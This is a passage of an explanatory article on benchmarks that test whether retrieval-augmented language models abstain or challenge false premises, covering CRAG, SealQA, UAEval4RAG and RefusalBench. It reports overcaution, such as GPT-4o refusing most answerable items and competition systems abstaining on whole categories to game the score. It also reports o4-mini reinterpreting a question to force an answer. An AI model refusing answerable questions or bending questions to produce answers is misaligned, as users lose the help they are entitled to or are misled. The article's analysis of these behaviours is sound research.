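The Augmentation condition has the most questions and gives the most useful comparison. The model lacks the relevant knowledge but is given source documents that should let it spot the altered detail in a false premise. GPT-4.1 answered 87.7% of valid questions but identified only 3.4% of false premises. GPT-5 identified 46.3% of false premises, still 38 points below its score on valid questions.

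GPT-4.1 didn't abstain on most of these questions either. When the source documents were retrieved, the judge models marked only 3.4% of its responses to all questions, or at most about 32 responses, as "not attempted", the category for "I don't know". Even if all of these were to false-premise questions, GPT-4.1 must have given some other wrong response to about 100 of the 135. Some of those could be corrections that lacked the required label, but the instruction to answer in as few words as possible makes direct answers more likely.

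Scores for valid questions in the Hopeless condition were also surprisingly high, since neither the model's memory nor the retrieved documents should have been enough to answer them. Do and colleagues suggest that other documents sometimes contained the answer or helped the model work it out. Kochergin and Konovalov found the same weakness in labels based on a fixed list of source documents.

### Why search results seldom correct the question

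A search engine returns pages that resemble the query, and few pages mention that something didn't happen. Vu and colleagues tested Google Search on its own, using the text in its answer box as the response, or the first result's snippet if there was no box. Under Strict grading, this answered 48.9% of the valid questions but corrected only 11.3% of the false premises (14 of 124).

One of their examples asks when Amazon became the first listed company worth more than $3 trillion. According to the retrieved snippets, Apple was the first American company to reach that value, Amazon's value peaked at about $1.9 trillion in 2021, and Amazon later became the first public company to lose $1 trillion. The model has to infer from the peak that Amazon never reached $3 trillion, because no snippet states this. The story about Amazon's loss matches the question's wording especially closely. Google highlighted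 "Amazon Becomes", "First Public Company" and "Trillion" in it, and a careless reader could mistake its date, November 2022, for the answer.

With more search results, the model is more likely to see a fact that conflicts with the premise. GPT-4's Strict accuracy on false-premise questions rose from 62.9% with one search result to 75.0% with 15. In a later study of over-searching, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues measured how passages containing such negative evidence affect abstention.

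For *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) deliberately wrote questions that produce conflicting or unhelpful search results. One asks for the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. Most search results point to 1729, which is famous as the smallest *number* with this property. But 1729 isn't a cube, and by Fermat's Last Theorem no cube is the sum of two positive cubes.

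A model can also find the right evidence and then reinterpret the question so that it has an answer. Another SealQA question asks which female artist topped Spotify's list of most-streamed artists every year from 2020 to 2022. The correct response is that no female artist did. OpenAI's o4-mini found this evidence, and its reasoning included the fact that male artists had topped the list in those years. It then treated the question as being about a ranking of female artists only and answered Taylor Swift.

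SealQA reports results for false-premise questions with and without search, but only 11 of the 254 questions in its larger set have a false premise. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got 4 of them right without search and 6 with it, which Pham and colleagues report as 36.4% and 54.5%. Of the 17 models tested both ways, 12 did better with search, four did the same and one did worse. Search seems to help more often than it hurts, even though the questions were meant to mislead models that search. But all 17 comparisons use the same 11 questions, so another set could easily give a different result.

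## CRAG: a score that charges for wrong answers

CRAG, the Comprehensive RAG Benchmark, differs from FreshQA in deducting a point for a wrong answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), most of them at Meta, introduced it in *CRAG*. It has 4,409 questions about finance, sports, music, films and general topics, in eight types:

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 27% | A person's date of birth |
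| Simple fact with a condition | 16% | A stock's price on a given date |
| Set | 9% | The continents in the southern hemisphere |
| Comparison | 12% | Whether Adele or Ed Sheeran started performing earlier |
| Aggregation | 11% | How many Oscars Meryl Streep has won |
| Several steps | 9% | Who acted in Ang Lee's latest film |
| Calculation or reasoning | 4% | How many days Thurgood Marshall served on the Supreme Court |
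| False premise | 12% | The name of Taylor Swift's rap album before she moved to pop |

Swift has never released a rap album. CRAG has 525 questions of this kind, compared with 150 in FreshQA.

### Stored pages and a fixed clock

Yang and colleagues entered the text of each question into Brave Search and saved up to 50 full web pages per question, about 220,000 in all. They also built a knowledge graph, a database of facts about 2.6 million people, companies, songs and other entities, including decoys with similar names. Systems query it through 38 simulated interfaces, such as one that takes a company's stock symbol and returns its price history.

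CRAG has three tasks. In Task 1, the system gets five web pages per question. Task 2 adds the knowledge graph, and Task 3 increases the number of pages to 50. The system cannot write its own web queries in any task, so CRAG tests RAG systems rather than search agents.

CRAG uses frozen pages because many of the answers change. About 10% of the questions have answers that change within seconds, such as Costco's stock price today, and another 13% have answers that can change daily. Yang and colleagues collected the pages and database records for these questions when they asked them, and each system receives that time along with the question. "Today" therefore means the same day for every system, whenever the test is run. This avoids the shifting answers of FreshQA, but CRAG still becomes dated in another way. A model trained after 2024 may have learned facts from its training data that earlier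 models had to look up, and it has to ignore whatever happened after the question's date.

Yang and colleagues estimate that the top five stored pages contain the answer to 69% of questions, and that all 50 pages contain it for 85%. They consider the missing answers useful for testing whether a system admits that it doesn't know. But CRAG counts only false-premise questions as unanswerable. When the pages lack the answer to any other question, a system that answers correctly from memory gets full credit, and one that abstains gets zero.

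### The scoring rule

Human graders give 1 point for a perfect response, 0.5 for an acceptable one with minor errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for an incorrect one. "Missing" covers "I don't know", an empty response and a request for clarification. The average score, which Yang and colleagues call truthfulness, is usually written as a percentage. Automatic grading uses two judge models and combines the perfect and acceptable grades, so the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

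When a question has a false premise, such as one asking for the title of Taylor Swift's rap album, the correct response is "invalid question". "I don't know" counts as missing and earns 0, and a made-up title earns −1. Meta's competition rules (2024) require the same phrase, and the grading prompt that Yang and colleagues published accepts nothing else. The reply "Taylor Swift has never made a rap album" would therefore presumably fail automatic grading, although FreshQA would accept it and it tells the user more.

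A right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one (*k* = 1), so a system should answer only when it is at least 50% sure. The same goes for "invalid question", which loses a point if the premise was true. Let *p* be the probability that the system's best direct answer is right and *q* the probability that the premise is false. The direct answer scores 2*p* − 1 on average, and "invalid question" scores 2*q* − 1. A direct answer can't be right if the premise is false, so *p* and *q* add up to at most 1 and can't both be above one half. The system should choose the response whose probability of being right is above one half and abstain if there is none. A system that called every question invalid would score about −76%, because it would be right on 12% of questions and wrong on 88%.

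A system that always abstains scores zero, which is better than any system that is wrong more often than right. Yang and colleagues tested eight models in four settings, without retrieval and in each of the three tasks, and 23 of the 32 scores were negative. Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, answered 16.4% of questions correctly in Task 1 and 83.1% incorrectly, for a score of −66.7%. Without retrieval, FLAN-T5, an older model, answered only 9.4% of questions correctly but abstained on 82%, so its score of 0.7% was higher than that of Llama 3 8B, which answered 23.7% correctly and scored −10.1%.

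### How retrieval replaced abstentions with wrong answers

The two best models in these tests were OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Yang and colleagues told both to say "I don't know" when unsure. Their simple RAG systems pasted search snippets into the prompt in the original order until the allotted space was full. All figures are percentages.

| System, 2024 | Right | Wrong | Missing | Score |
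|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 33.5 | 13.5 | 53.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Task 1 | 35.9 | 28.2 | 35.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Task 2 | 41.3 | 25.1 | 33.6 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Task 3 | 43.6 | 30.1 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3 70B alone | 32.3 | 28.9 | 38.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, Task 1 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, Task 2 | 37.5 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, Task 3 | 40.6 | 31.6 | 27.8 | 9.1 |

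Retrieval raised both models' accuracy, but it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score in every task. With five web pages, the model's abstention rate fell by 17 percentage points, while wrong answers rose by 15 points and right answers by 2. In Task 3, abstentions fell by 27 points, while right answers rose by 10 and wrong answers by 17. If those extra answers all came from questions on which the model had previously abstained, about 38% of them were right, below the 50% needed to keep the score from falling. The published rates don't track individual questions, so some answers may have changed in other ways, such as from right to wrong.

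Llama 3 70B improved with retrieval on both measures. It had been less cautious to begin with, and its rate of wrong answers hardly changed.

Yang and colleagues blame irrelevant search results for the extra errors. Retrieval lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 4 points on questions about the most popular entities, where its memory was best, and raised it by 6 or 7 points on the less popular ones. For more than 30% of questions, the search results contained the answer but the prompt had no room for it, so a better system would have done better with the same pages.

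Commercial products did much better. Yang and colleagues asked five of them the questions between May and July 2024, with each product using its own search engine on the live web, and had people grade the responses.

| Product, 2024 | Perfect | Acceptable | Wrong | Missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 62.6 | 11.7 | 17.9 | 7.8 | 50.6 |
| Gemini Advanced | 60.8 | 10.1 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 49.3 |
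| ChatGPT Plus | 59.8 | 13.3 | 25.0 | 1.9 | 41.5 |
| Meta's smart-glasses assistant | 52.5 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 21.8 | 41.4 |
| Perplexity | 55.8 | 8.8 | 25.3 | 10.1 | 34.9 |

The best product gave a perfect answer to 63% of questions but scored only 51%, because it was wrong on 18%. The gap between these scores and those of the simple systems is approximate, because the graders and documents differed.

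False-premise questions were among the hardest for the simple RAG systems, but Yang and colleagues found that the commercial products did significantly better on them. With all questions weighted equally, a system that answers "I don't know" to every false-premise question scores about 12 points below perfect, and one that invents an answer every time scores about 24 below.

### The 2024 competition

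Meta used CRAG for the 2024 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition. It drew more than 2,000 participants and 5,500 submissions, according to AIcrowd's *Meta CRAG Challenge 2024 Winners Announcement* (2024). db3, a team from Peking University, won all three tasks.

Published figures for the winning scores differ. Xia, Chen and Gao (2024), the members of db3, give 28.4%, 42.7% and 47.8% for the three tasks in *Winning Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 24*. Dong (2025), who co-wrote the CRAG paper, lists 30%, 32% and 36% in her slides *Providing Factual Information with Dual Neural Knowledge*. Question weighting probably explains most of the difference. According to AIcrowd's *Final Evaluation Process & Team Scores*, the final results gave more weight to the question types people ask most often. Similar weights raised Copilot Pro's score from 50.6% to 60.5%.

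Even the lower set of figures is a large improvement. The team used Llama 3 8B, which had scored −24.1% in Task 3 as part of a simple RAG system. Part of the gain came from better retrieval, and part from teaching the model when to abstain. Xia and colleagues first tried an instruction to say "i don't know" when unsure. It reduced wrong answers, but the model also began to abstain on questions it had been getting right. They then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired response. They chose the response for each training question as follows:

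1. If the question has a false premise, the response is "invalid question".
2. Otherwise, the untrained model answers the question with the retrieved text in view. If it is right, the response is the correct answer.
3. If it is wrong and the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer, the response is "i don't know".
4. If it is wrong although the text does contain the answer, the response is the correct answer, in the hope that the model will learn to read more carefully.

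This ties abstention to what the system can do. A question still counts as answerable if the model remembers a fact that is missing from the pages. Xia and colleagues report that the trained model judged more accurately when to abstain and recognised some false premises, "saving many points". In Tasks 2 and 3 they also used abstention to choose between sources, trying the knowledge graph first and turning to the web pages only if the first response was "i don't know".

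A cruder way to gain points is to abstain on whole categories of question. Xia and colleagues noticed that their accuracy on fast-changing financial questions was close to zero and expected the model to learn to decline them. Another entry, *Revisiting the Solution of Meta KDD Cup 2024* (2024), filtered its finished answers by subject and by how quickly the facts change. Real-time questions make up about 10% of CRAG, so a system that gets 10% of them right and 90% wrong would raise its score by 8 points if it declined them all. That is sensible for a system with no reliable source of stock prices, but the system would abstain even when a page it had retrieved contained the price.

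AIcrowd also awarded a prize in each task for the best results on false-premise questions. None of the three winners finished in the top three overall. This is weak evidence of how much false premises mattered, because the top three teams may not have been eligible for these prizes. None of them won a prize for any question type in the same task.

### CRAG-MM and the 2025 competition

*CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the successor to CRAG, consists of questions about photographs, most of them from smart glasses. A typical question is whether the product in view is cheaper on Amazon. The benchmark has 6,462 single questions and 1,956 conversations of two to six turns. Systems can now write their own queries to search a fixed collection of 800,000 web pages. None of the six question types covers false premises, so the benchmark rewards systems that decline to answer when they are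 likely to be wrong, but it doesn't test whether they challenge a false premise.

Single questions keep the 1, 0 and −1 scoring. In a conversation, two wrong or missing answers in a row end the session, and the remaining turns score zero. Wang and colleagues meant this to imitate a user who gives up. It also gives the system more reason to answer rather than abstain. Suppose the previous turn failed and the system expects to earn *V* points from the turns after this one. Abstaining now ends the conversation and earns nothing more. Answering earns 1 + *V* if right and −1 if wrong, so it scores at least as well on average when the probability of being right, *p*, is at least 1/(2 + *V*). If *V* is 1, the threshold drops from one half to one third.

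The latest results date from September 2025, so they don't cover the newest models. The table shows results on single questions, and its last column gives the score recalculated with a penalty of 2 for each wrong answer.

| System, 2025 | Right | Wrong | Missing | Score | Score if *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RAG, Llama 3.2 11B | 35.3 | 43.9 | 20.8 | −8.6 | −52.5 |
| Competition winner, same base model | 29.3 | 9.6 | 61.2 | 19.7 | 10.1 |
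| Claude Sonnet 4 with search | 45.7 | 48.5 | 5.8 | −2.8 | −51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 58.2 | 38.7 | 3.1 | 19.5 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 with search | 62.7 | 30.5 | 6.8 | 32.2 | 1.7 |

The winning team answered fewer questions correctly than the simple system built on the same model. Its 28-point advantage came entirely from replacing wrong answers with abstentions. The comparison is approximate because the winner's figures come from a private test set and the simple system's come from the public one.

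Heavy abstention was common in this competition. Team db3 won the grand prize using "refusal training" (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25*). *A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in the task with only image search, its system abstained on 71% of questions and every other team on the leaderboard abstained on more than 80%. That system beat the runner-up by 52% in the manual grading, so abstaining more often than other teams did not always lead to a better result. A system raises its expected score by answering any question it is more likely to get right than wrong.

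The judge model that grades answers is less reliable than the 99% agreement with human graders reported by Wang and colleagues suggests. The precision and recall they give for each grade imply that about 87% of the responses in that check were abstentions, which are easy to recognise. The judge misgraded roughly one in eleven of the rest, mostly by marking right answers as wrong, which lowers a system's score by two points each time.

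### Whether a wrong answer should cost one point

Yang and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that invented answers harm users' trust. That is a good reason to penalize wrong answers, but it doesn't show that the penalty should equal the reward for a right answer. The size of the penalty can change which system scores higher. GPT-4 Turbo with Task 3 retrieval beats GPT-4 Turbo alone if the penalty is below about 0.6 points, and loses if it is higher. On CRAG-MM, the competition winner and Gemini are almost level with a penalty of 1 point, although Gemini gave twice as many right answers and four times as many wrong ones. With a penalty of 2 points, the winner also overtakes GPT-5.

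Someone wearing smart glasses who asks which other films a director made can easily tolerate a mistake, and would probably prefer Gemini to a system that declines 61% of questions. Someone about to buy shares based on a quoted price has more to lose from a false figure than from no answer. CRAG deducts one point for a wrong answer in both cases. That is lenient for the share buyer, because a system that is right 51% of the time and wrong 49% still scores above one that always abstains. With the penalty of 4 points that Do Rosario and colleagues use, all five commercial products from 2024 would have scored below zero.

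Equal weights do make the score easy to read, and because both papers publish the rates of right, wrong and missing answers, anyone can recalculate it with another penalty. But the result is only a rough guide, because developers tune their systems to the scoring rule they expect. The competition teams knew the penalty and trained for it. Wang and colleagues told the commercial models to say "I don't know" if unsure but didn't tell them the penalty for a wrong answer. Some of the difference in abstention between the two groups may therefore reflect the teams' advantage in knowing the rule. Stating the penalty in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, would remove that advantage.

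## UAEval4RAG and RefusalBench: tests built from a given set of documents

SQuAD 2.0, FreshQA and CRAG each have a fixed set of public questions. A hospital that runs a RAG assistant over its own guidelines learns little from these questions about how the assistant will respond when the guidelines don't contain the answer. Its response depends on what the guidelines do contain and how close the nearest passage comes to answering the question.

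Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, add that general unanswerable questions can be too easy. For example, they expect a chatbot built on documents about Disney to decline a question about how to commit a financial crime, because its search finds nothing relevant. Such a question doesn't show how the chatbot would handle an unanswerable request about Disney.

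### Supplying only irrelevant documents

Models often answer even when the search has found nothing useful. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) reran a simple test of this, called negative rejection, from the Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB). The model receives a question with documents that don't contain the answer and should reply that the documents are insufficient. The rejection rate is the share of questions on which it does so.

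They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini in five configurations each. One was RGB's ordinary setup, and the other four used GraphRAG, which organises the retrieved text into a graph of entities and relations before the model answers. Both models rejected fewer than half of the questions in every configuration. The highest rejection rates, 42.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 33% for GPT-3.5, came with a prompt that told the model to rely on the documents and to refuse if they were insufficient. With GraphRAG's default prompt, GPT-4o-mini rejected only 12.7%.

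Both models are old, and the rejection rate counts a correct answer from memory as a failure. Yet Amamou and colleagues describe the skill as declining to answer when neither the documents nor the model's own knowledge is enough. On a different task in RGB, the two models answered 93% and 96% of questions correctly without any documents. Some of the failures may therefore be correct answers, but the paper doesn't count how many.

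### How UAEval4RAG writes its requests

RGB tests one kind of gap with one set of questions. Peng and colleagues' framework, UAEval4RAG, generates unanswerable requests from any collection of documents. It covers six categories:

| Category | Example | Why a text-only system can't answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | Who was the Prime Minister in 1956? | The request doesn't name a country |
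| False premise | The date and time of the first Disney resort in Georgia | Georgia has no Disney resort |
| Nonsensical | How long all 22 million residents of Beijing would take to walk to Shanghai | The scenario is impossible |
| Unsupported format | A photo of Disney | The system produces only text |
| Unsafe | How to disable the seat-belt warning in other people's cars | The answer could cause harm |
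| Out of database | How to create a social media account with Wheel of Names, a tool for random draws | A news article covers it, but the documents don't |

Only out-of-database requests are unanswerable purely because the documents lack the necessary information. The unsafe requests test refusal based on harm rather than on missing or defective information.

For the first five categories, the program picks a random passage and gives it to a language model along with the category's definition and some examples. The model writes a request based on the passage and explains why the request fits the category. A second prompt then checks both. In the check for underspecified requests, "Is a pet allowed?" passes because it needs a location, but "Who painted 'A Young Woman Reading'?" fails because the title may belong to only one painting.

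Out-of-database requests take more work, since they have to concern the documents' subject without having an answer in them:

1. A language model extracts three to five key phrases from the documents.
2. The program collects recent news articles about those phrases.
3. A language model turns each article into a question with an answer.
4. The program searches the original documents for the six passages closest to the question.
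5. A language model tries to answer the question from those passages. If its answer matches the one from the news article, the program discards the question. Otherwise, it keeps the question as out of database.

The news articles make the answer likely to be new, and the key phrases keep the question close to the documents. But the check covers only six passages, so it would miss an answer in any other passage. Kochergin and Konovalov's glucose-meter question shows how a label can be wrong when the search misses a passage. Tests that delete the supporting passages from an index at least start from a fact whose location is known.

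The check can also approve a question that the documents do answer, if their answer differs from the news. An example in the checking prompt compares two statements about a financial report, one giving the end of Disney's fiscal year as October 2021 and the other as October 2023. The prompt treats these as a mismatch, so the question would count as out of database, even though a system that gave the 2021 date would be accurately reporting its documents.

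Three of the authors reviewed 100 generated requests for each of two document collections and found that 92% fitted their category. But they judged the requests against the category definitions and didn't search the whole collection for answers.

### Acceptable responses and the joint score

UAEval4RAG uses a judge model to grade each response in two ways. The *unanswered ratio* is the share of requests that the system rejects. A separate ratio covers responses that ask for clarification. The *acceptable ratio* is the share of responses that meet the criteria for the request's category. For a false premise, the system can either refuse or point out the mistake. For an unsupported format, it has to explain that it can't handle that format.

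A reply can count toward one ratio but not the other. A system asked "Is a pet allowed?" might reply that it depends on the location and that one Disney campsite, for example, allows pets. The judge counts this as answered but acceptable. If a user asks to hear a recording of the storming of the Bastille and the system replies that it couldn't find one, the judge counts this as unanswered but unacceptable, because the reply implies that the system could have played a recording.

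Peng and colleagues' criteria are inconsistent for underspecified requests. The published list accepts an explicit refusal, but the judge's prompt gives "I don't know" as an example of an unacceptable reply to the question about the Prime Minister. This could partly explain the low scores in this category, where GPT-4o got only 17% on one collection. The judge is also imperfect, as three judge models agreed with the researchers' labels on 81% to 84% of 150 responses.

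To rank systems, Peng and colleagues combine the acceptable ratio with *correctness*, the share of ordinary questions that a system answers correctly:

joint score = 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × acceptable ratio.

A system with 88.4% correctness and an acceptable ratio of 49.0% scores 0.7 × 88.4 + 0.3 × 49.0, or 76.6. Under these weights, one point of correctness counts as much as about 2.3 points of the acceptable ratio. Peng and colleagues say users should choose weights to suit their application.

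### What changed the results

The main experiments used the Wikipedia text behind TriviaQA, a set of mostly simple questions, and MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts. For each set, Peng and colleagues tested 27 combinations of search components, with GPT-4o as the model, on 500 ordinary questions and 600 generated requests.

No combination came first on both kinds of question. On MuSiQue, the combination with the highest correctness (52.2%) had an acceptable ratio of 55.7%. The one with the highest acceptable ratio (65.2%) answered only 35.0% of the ordinary questions correctly. On TriviaQA, the combination with the highest acceptable ratio (59.3%) was almost 5 points below the best correctness of 88.4%.

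Much of this conflict came from the reranker, a model that reorders the retrieved passages before the answering model reads them. Using GPT-4o as the reranker raised the acceptable ratio by up to 8 points but lowered correctness by 4 to 11 points. The system also attempted fewer ordinary questions, perhaps because the reranker removed passages the system needed. The joint score fell in all six comparisons.

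The choice of retriever mattered more for MuSiQue, where keyword search gave about 35% correctness and vector search with the same reranker gave 44% to 52%. Peng and colleagues note that the three best combinations by joint score differed between the two collections. This is weak evidence that each collection needs its own design, because the top three on TriviaQA were within 0.2 points, and another sample of 500 questions could easily change their order.

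Changing the prompt made a much larger difference. The default prompt only supplied the retrieved text. With a "checklist" prompt, the model had to look for missing details, false assumptions, nonsense, unsupported formats, safety concerns and insufficient knowledge. With a "documents only" prompt, it had to answer from the supplied text or refuse.

| Documents and search method | Prompt | Correctness | Acceptable ratio | Joint score |
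|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, vector search | Default | 88.4 | 49.0 | 76.6 |
| | Checklist | 87.2 | 84.7 | 86.5 |
| | Documents only | 74.8 | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| MuSiQue, vector search with reranker | Default | 52.2 | 55.7 | 53.2 |
| | Checklist | 38.2 | 90.2 | 53.8 |
| | Documents only | 18.0 | 87.8 | 38.9 |
| MuSiQue, combined search methods | Default | 49.0 | 61.7 | 52.8 |
| | Checklist | 44.0 | 85.8 | 56.5 |
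| | Documents only | 16.0 | 88.0 | 37.6 |

(For the default and checklist prompts in the last group, the paper prints joint scores of 62.8 and 86.5, which don't fit its formula. The table gives the values that do.)

On TriviaQA, the checklist prompt nearly removed the conflict between answering and abstaining. On MuSiQue with vector search, it lowered correctness by 14 points, more than the "slight decline" that Peng and colleagues describe. It still had a small lead in the weighted score there, but the default prompt would lead if correctness had a weight of 0.72 instead of 0.7.

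The checklist closely follows the test's six categories, so its success shows that GPT-4o can check for defects it has been told to expect. An organisation whose users ask other kinds of unanswerable questions may see a smaller gain.

When Peng and colleagues compared models on TriviaQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an acceptable ratio of 77.0% and GPT-4o had 52.5%, while their correctness was almost equal. On MuSiQue, the acceptable ratios were 87.8% and 59.8%, but Claude's correctness on the ordinary questions was 7 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's. Gemini Pro had the lowest joint score on both collections.

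The acceptable ratio weights all six categories equally, which makes Claude's lead hard to interpret. About 18 points of its 24.5-point lead on TriviaQA came from nonsensical, unsupported-format and unsafe requests. On the other three categories, which are closer to the unanswerable questions in earlier benchmarks, Claude averaged 73% and GPT-4o 60%. For an organisation concerned with gaps in its documents, the out-of-database figure alone is more useful. It was 95% for Claude and 81% for GPT-4o.

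All three models did relatively well on false premises, with acceptable ratios of 73% to 94%, but GPT-4.1 missed nearly all of those in IRB. UAEval4RAG accepts any explicit refusal, which explains some of the difference. IRB's single altered details may also be harder to notice than a Disney resort that doesn't exist.

### Questions that need several documents

An out-of-database request in UAEval4RAG usually comes from one news article and asks for one fact. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted unanswerable questions that require a system to combine information from several documents.

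A system can sometimes answer a question that appears to need several facts without connecting those facts. For example, if a question asks where the director of a film was born, and only one of the supplied passages mentions a birthplace, the system can return that place without finding out who directed the film. Researchers call this a *shortcut* or disconnected reasoning.

Like Peng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues first extract topics from a collection and find recent articles about them, in this case from news sites and databases of scientific papers. They split the articles and the collection's documents into passages, then form groups of two to six passages, with at least one from the articles in each group. A language model then writes questions that need information from across the group.

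If every passage in the group comes from outside the collection, the question is fully unanswerable. If only some do, it is partially unanswerable. For example, the collection might describe the design of a drug trial while only a newer article gives the result. Partially unanswerable questions are a demanding test of abstention because the system finds real evidence for part of the answer. The number of passages and the share from outside the collection control the difficulty.

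A language model then checks that the ten closest passages in the collection don't answer the question. Another check discards questions that need fewer steps than intended or have unclear answers. The method produced 3,048 questions from two collections.

Liu and colleagues measured shortcuts with a modified version of each test, which shows how well a model can score without connecting the passages. They divided the model's score on this version by its score on the normal one. The ratio was as high as 96.7% for MultiHop-RAG, an earlier set of multi-step questions, and at most 23.6% for the new questions. The largest reduction they report is 81.0%.

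In this experiment, the models received all the passages needed to answer, including the outside ones. The result shows that the answerable questions are hard to solve with shortcuts, but it doesn't show that a system that abstains has identified the missing fact. The best model scored only 31.9 on answering the new questions, compared with 84.4 on MultiHop-RAG. Some of that drop may reflect faulty questions or reference answers rather than difficult reasoning, since language models did nearly all the checking and the authors reviewed only some examples.

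In the abstention tests, the RAG systems had only the original collection. They gave fewer acceptable responses to the new questions than to UAEval4RAG's, and their acceptable ratios fell as the number of steps rose. Systems using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also struggled.

The systems answered some questions from both sets correctly, although the collection should not have contained answers to either set. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' memory, but the check may also have missed a passage containing the answer. Correct answers were less common on the new questions, which draw on articles published after the models' training. This advantage is temporary because later models may train on the same articles, but the program can generate new questions from newer articles.

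### RefusalBench: defects added to answerable questions

UAEval4RAG and Liu and colleagues' method both generate new questions without changing the documents. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) starts with an answerable question and the passages that answer it, then uses a language model to introduce a defect into the passages, the question or both. An item counts as unanswerable if the supplied passages no longer support a single answer, regardless of what the model may know from training.

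There are six types of defect:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question asks how much "the bat" weighs, and the text mentions both an animal and a baseball bat |
| Contradiction | The text gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The question asks for the chief executive's name, and the text describes only the products |
| False premise | The question asks why a company's Mars division failed, and the text states that it has none |
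| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for the average salary of 50 employees, and the text gives two salaries |
| Opinion or prediction | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the text gives only their dimensions |

Each type comes in three intensities. A low-intensity change leaves the question answerable, so a system that refuses is too cautious. After a medium- or high-intensity change, the system should refuse. There are 176 instructions for making these changes, about ten for each combination of type and intensity.

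One published example starts with the question "When did the East India Company take control of India?" and a passage saying that the company "gained a foothold in India in 1611". The expected answer is 1611. The instruction for altering the example is to create confusion between two things with the same name. The new question asks when "the company" took control of India, and the new passage adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company setting up posts there in the same period. The model should now refuse because it is unclear which company the question means.

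The example also shows how hard it is to assign a single correct reason for refusing. Gaining a foothold isn't the same as taking control, so a careful reader might say that even the original passage doesn't contain the answer. A model that refused the altered question for this reason would get no credit for that reason, because the label is "ambiguous".

Muhamed and colleagues applied the changes to 100 base questions with one passage each, taken from Natural Questions, and to another 100 with ten passages each. Four language models made the changes, and the same four checked every result. An item was kept only if all four approved it. On the single-passage test, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro approved more than 99% of what they checked, so most rejections came from the other two models. A human expert then reviewed 180 items from each test and approved 93.1% of those with one passage and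 88.3% of those with ten.

Generating new items is meant to prevent models from memorising the test. By Muhamed and colleagues' formula, 738 fresh, independent items would be enough to estimate a model's score to within 5 points with 95% confidence. But their published results come from two fixed sets of about 1,500 items, each built from only 100 questions. Variants of the same question aren't independent, so the scores are less certain than scores from the same number of independent items would be.

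### Refusing for the right reason

In each test, the model must either answer or return one of several refusal codes. Muhamed and colleagues define *refusal accuracy* as the share of unanswerable items that a model refuses with the correct code. This is stricter than abstention accuracy, which gives credit for any refusal. They tested more than 30 models and model variants, the newest from 2025. The table shows results for six of them, in percent.

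| Model | One passage: answer accuracy | Abstention accuracy | Refusal accuracy | Ten passages: answer quality | Abstention accuracy | Refusal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 71.0 | 78.5 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9 | 85.0 | 46.3 | 63.8 | 52.9 | 27.8 |
| Nova Premier | 59.8 | 84.3 | 47.9 | 68.0 | 46.3 | 27.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.7 | 89.1 | 73.0 | 67.3 | 53.0 | 36.1 |
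| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.5 | 89.9 | 62.3 | 42.4 | 70.3 | 47.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.2 | 95.7 | 51.8 | 10.4 | 94.0 | 39.9 |

"Answer quality" is the share of answerable items on which the model gives a relevant answer supported by the relevant passages.

Muhamed and colleagues emphasise that no leading model reached 50% refusal accuracy with ten passages. DeepSeek-R1, the best at 47.4%, abstained on 70.3% of the unanswerable items but often gave the wrong reason. Across models, the most common mistake was to say that information was missing. On the single-passage test, models gave this reason for 82% of the items with the wrong level of detail. It is a reasonable answer when a question asks for an average salary and the text gives only two salaries out of 50, and it at least doesn't mislead the user with an invented average. Abstention accuracy is therefore the better guide to how often a model would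 mislead someone, while refusal accuracy matters more if a program uses the reason to decide what to do next.

Claude 4 Sonnet did much worse with more passages, answering 11% of the unanswerable items when given one passage and 47% when given ten. The two sets use different base questions, so the number of passages may not be the only cause.

GPT-4o has the highest abstention accuracy in the table, largely because it refuses so often. It declined 63% of the answerable items with one passage and 89% of those with ten. Every leading model had answered the original single-passage questions correctly, so small changes that should have made no difference triggered GPT-4o's refusals, or perhaps the prompt did, since it describes seven refusal codes in detail.

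Models that answer more accurately don't reliably refuse better. In the table, o4-mini has the highest answer accuracy with one passage but the lowest abstention accuracy. Within a model family, increasing size can also improve one without the other. Qwen 1.5's answer accuracy rose from 13.0% at 4 billion parameters to 56.1% at 7 billion, but its refusal accuracy stayed below 17% at every size up to 72 billion. Llama 3.1's refusal accuracy tripled between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, while its answer accuracy fell slightly.

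Refusal accuracy rose with model size in Llama and in a third family, OLMo-2, so Muhamed and colleagues go too far when they say that scale doesn't improve performance. Their results better support their other claim, that the two skills develop independently.

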